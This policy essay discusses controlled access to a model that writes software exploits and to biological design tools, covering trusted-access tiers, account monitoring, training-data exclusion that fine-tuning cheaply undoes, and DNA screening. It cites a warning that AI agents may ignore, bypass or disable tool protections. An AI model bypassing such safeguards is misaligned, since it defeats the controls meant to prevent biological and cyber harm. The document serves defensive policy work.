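This developer's tests show that its new model can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. Organised criminal groups would gain the most. Comparable open models are probably four to seven months away.

The developer should keep the weights on its own servers and offer two versions. The public version can look for flaws but won't write exploits, while the version for approved organisations can do both. The monitoring system has to be able to suspend an account within minutes, and the developer should keep records long enough to connect separate requests.

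The version for approved users is the weak point. In the example above, a skilled attacker had a 36% chance of getting past all three controls. If approval removes the filter, that chance doubles to 72%. To bring it back to 36%, monitoring would have to catch 55% of skilled intruders instead of 10%.

The monitoring system could use information that an intruder can't easily fake. Each approved organisation could register the systems it has permission to test, and the developer could pause work on any other target until someone has checked it. Hardware keys and a short list of named users would also make approved accounts harder to steal. Registration would be awkward for researchers who study software that belongs to others, so they would need a separate route, such as testing copies in an isolated environment.

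The developer also has to decide when the restriction ends. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) recommends that the developer record at the start which ability caused the concern, what evidence would allow release, who will evaluate it and who will decide. Without this record, a pause can turn into protection from competitors.

Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, about 200 per partner. At ten repairs a week, a team would need 20 weeks to fix its share, slightly longer than a four-month lead over open models. A fixed 30-day restriction would therefore end with most of the work undone. A better condition for release is that users have installed repairs for most of the serious flaws, with a review date in case open models catch up first.

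The developer should loosen the controls if an open model does equally well on the same tests or a narrower filter blocks the same attacks. It should tighten them if testers find a universal jailbreak that produces working exploits, if someone uses an approved account against an unregistered target, or if there is any sign that the weights have been copied.

### A biological design tool that runs on a user's own computer

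Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. They predict what a change will do or propose new designs. In this case, a university lab has built one that redesigns the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies into cells, so that patients' immune systems won't destroy the virus. The lab worries that someone could adapt the tool to a dangerous virus. The tool runs on an ordinary desktop computer, and the lab has no security staff.

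Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The report proposes sorting tools into four levels of risk, with lighter requirements for people who use a hosted version than for people who download the whole model.

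| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one harmless virus for gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
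| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason to use it |

For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, an email check and affiliation with a relevant institution may be enough. If access requires a reason, the user would also show an identity document or join a video call, and give evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the provider would check grant papers or speak to a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

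The lab's tool matches the level 3 example, so hosting would let it use the lighter check. But hosting protects a small tool less than a large one. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent person can rebuild a model from its code and training data unless the computing is too expensive. Computing for this tool may cost little, so withholding the weights achieves little if the lab publishes everything else. The lab first has to decide what to do with its training data, especially results from its own experiments that nobody else has.

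### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from developing a dangerous ability. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it released openly in February 2025. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants.

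The exclusion worked at first. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year after the release, reports that the model was worse at predicting things about human viruses and that its attempts to generate proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random". But anyone with the weights can continue the training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model then made better predictions about human viruses it had not seen. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 without the exclusion, so the experiment can't show how much of the missing ability returned. Better predictions are also well short of the ability to design a working virus.

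Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran the missing comparison on a different family of models. They trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, those trained without viral data gained only 36% of the improvement that the complete models made on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins. Users who don't study viruses therefore lost almost nothing. The loss on viral proteins was uneven, with most of it in one family of viruses and hardly any in some others.

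The effect of excluding data didn't last against further training. Even the largest model recovered fully when trained on the missing data, for about $80 of computing time. Excluding data can therefore stop a casual user from getting a dangerous answer by accident, and may delay someone who lacks the skill or the data to retrain a model, but it will hardly slow a trained biologist with a modest budget.

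Because retraining requires the missing data, some researchers want to control the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, the lowest of which covers the great majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers results that could teach a model how a virus with pandemic potential becomes more dangerous than its natural form. Approved scientists would work on the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment, sending their code in and taking out only checked results. Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. More than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on a narrow band of data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

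The proposal applies mainly to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. It also assumes that experimental results are more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences how well viruses will do, so the levels may need redrawing.

### Filters, agents and the companies that make DNA

A hosted tool could screen requests, but *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that a filter can't recognise every dangerous protein because nobody can reliably predict what a new one will do. It proposes three tiers of user checks modelled on those banks use against money laundering. The paper makes a good case for relying more on vetting than on filtering, though a simple filter can still flag requests that name a known dangerous pathogen.

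The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into a tool, and can operate specialised software for someone who couldn't do so alone. It recommends adding protections outside the tool, including screening by the companies that make DNA to order. Those companies can check the customer and the sequence even when all the developer's controls have failed.

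DNA screening is more independent of a tool's content filter than a second filter on the same server would be, but screening and the filter can still fail together. Some AI-designed sequences have evaded standard screening software. Upgraded software detects some of them, but the companies have to keep improving it as the design tools improve.

### Why many biologists object

Biologists' first objection is that a digital design isn't a weapon. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), which summarises a feature in *Nature*, describes how hard it is to turn a design into something that works. In one study, novices with access to language models did no better at practical laboratory tasks than novices using ordinary internet resources. In another, simple proteins redesigned to escape screening often kept their function, but enzymes didn't.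 This is strong evidence against restricting access to every tool. It is less reassuring about trained people, who already have the practical skills and may lack only the design.

Many scientists also think that these tools help defence more than attack, because the same software can speed up the development of antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. That supports wide access for defenders, which managed access is meant to allow, but it is hard to decide who counts as a defender. Trump and colleagues want trust to depend on a person's role, competence and accountability, and want to include scientists in the regions most likely to suffer an outbreak. A developer that relies on prestige and existing contracts would exclude many of those scientists.

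Poorer labs have the strongest complaint. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour well-funded, established institutions, particularly over those in the global South, but reply that hosting can widen access because users need neither powerful computers nor much programming skill. That is true of a large model like Evo 2. Hosting a tool that already runs on a desktop computer helps users much less, and makes them depend on an internet connection and on the host lab continuing to pay for the server.

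Restriction can also interfere with science and oversight. Many journals and funders expect authors to share their data and tools. One person interviewed for the NTI report said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) adds that limiting access can make it harder for outsiders to know what a model can do.

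Tiered access can reduce the conflict with publishing. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that experts disagreed about how much to reveal of a study showing how AI could help designs escape DNA screening. *Science* published the study, and Microsoft worked with a biosecurity organisation to arrange tiered access to the sensitive data and tools.

### What the lab should do

The lab should first find out what the tool can do. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral proteins, justifies a low risk rating partly by noting that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Publishing such reasoning is good practice, but the low percentage doesn't prove that the model is weak on those viruses. The lab should ask biosecurity experts to test the tool on viruses it wasn't built for, both before and after some further training.

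If the tool works only on the gene-therapy virus, the lab could publish the code and method, leave out any data on human pathogens that the tool doesn't need, and put the tool on a shared platform that checks users' affiliations. It would release the weights and its new experimental data only to people who pass the level 3 checks, including reviewers who want to repeat the work, and the licence would forbid passing them on. A small lab needs a shared platform because it can't run these checks for years as its staff come and go. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access of this kind for its own tools and data. Funders should pay for more such platforms, since otherwise doctoral students will end up doing this work.

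The lab should loosen the controls if an equally good tool is already open, or if experts find that the lab's tool fails on every other virus even after retraining. If the tool transfers easily to viruses that infect people, the lab should tighten the controls before release, because afterwards it may be too late. Evo 2 resembled Carter and Butchello's level 2 example when it came out. Scientists later trained it further on viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Those viruses don't infect people, but laboratory validation can raise a tool's risk level. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times.

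### What an outside judge should ask for

A regulator, journalist or large customer may have to judge a developer's controls without access to its systems. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) explains that this is hard because developers use different methods and baselines, pay less attention to trusted-access versions than to public ones, and reveal little about how they respond to new evidence of risk. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. The table applies the same approach to all four controls.

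| Ask the developer for | Be worried if |
|---|---|
| The harm it fears, the attackers it has in mind and the tools they already have | It names no attacker, or compares the model only with tools from years ago |
| Results with safeguards off, for every version that any customer can use | It tested only the public version |
| Missed attacks and false positives for each subject | It gives one average for all traffic |
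| The hours testers spent, their skill and access, and the version they attacked | It says only that nobody found a jailbreak |
| The results of one team's attempts to pass every control in turn | It multiplied the results of separate tests |
| The number of people with access, including contractors | It counts only organisations |
| The time from first misuse to first flag, and from flag to suspension | It reports only how many accounts it banned |
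| The number of wrongful refusals and bans, and how long appeals take | It has no appeals process, or doesn't count them |
| Written conditions for loosening or tightening, and who decides | It will act "when we are confident" |
| For a downloadable model, tests after further training | It tested only the original weights |

Some of these answers would help attackers, so a developer can reasonably keep details such as working jailbreaks out of public documents. It should still show them to an independent auditor, who can publish a summary. Otherwise, the public has to rely on the developer's own judgement of a product it wants to sell.

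A university lab can't produce most of these figures, but a judge can reasonably ask it for a short risk assessment, a list of the data it left out, and the results of testing the tool after further training. If the lab hasn't done that test, the judge should assume that someone else can restore whatever the lab removed.
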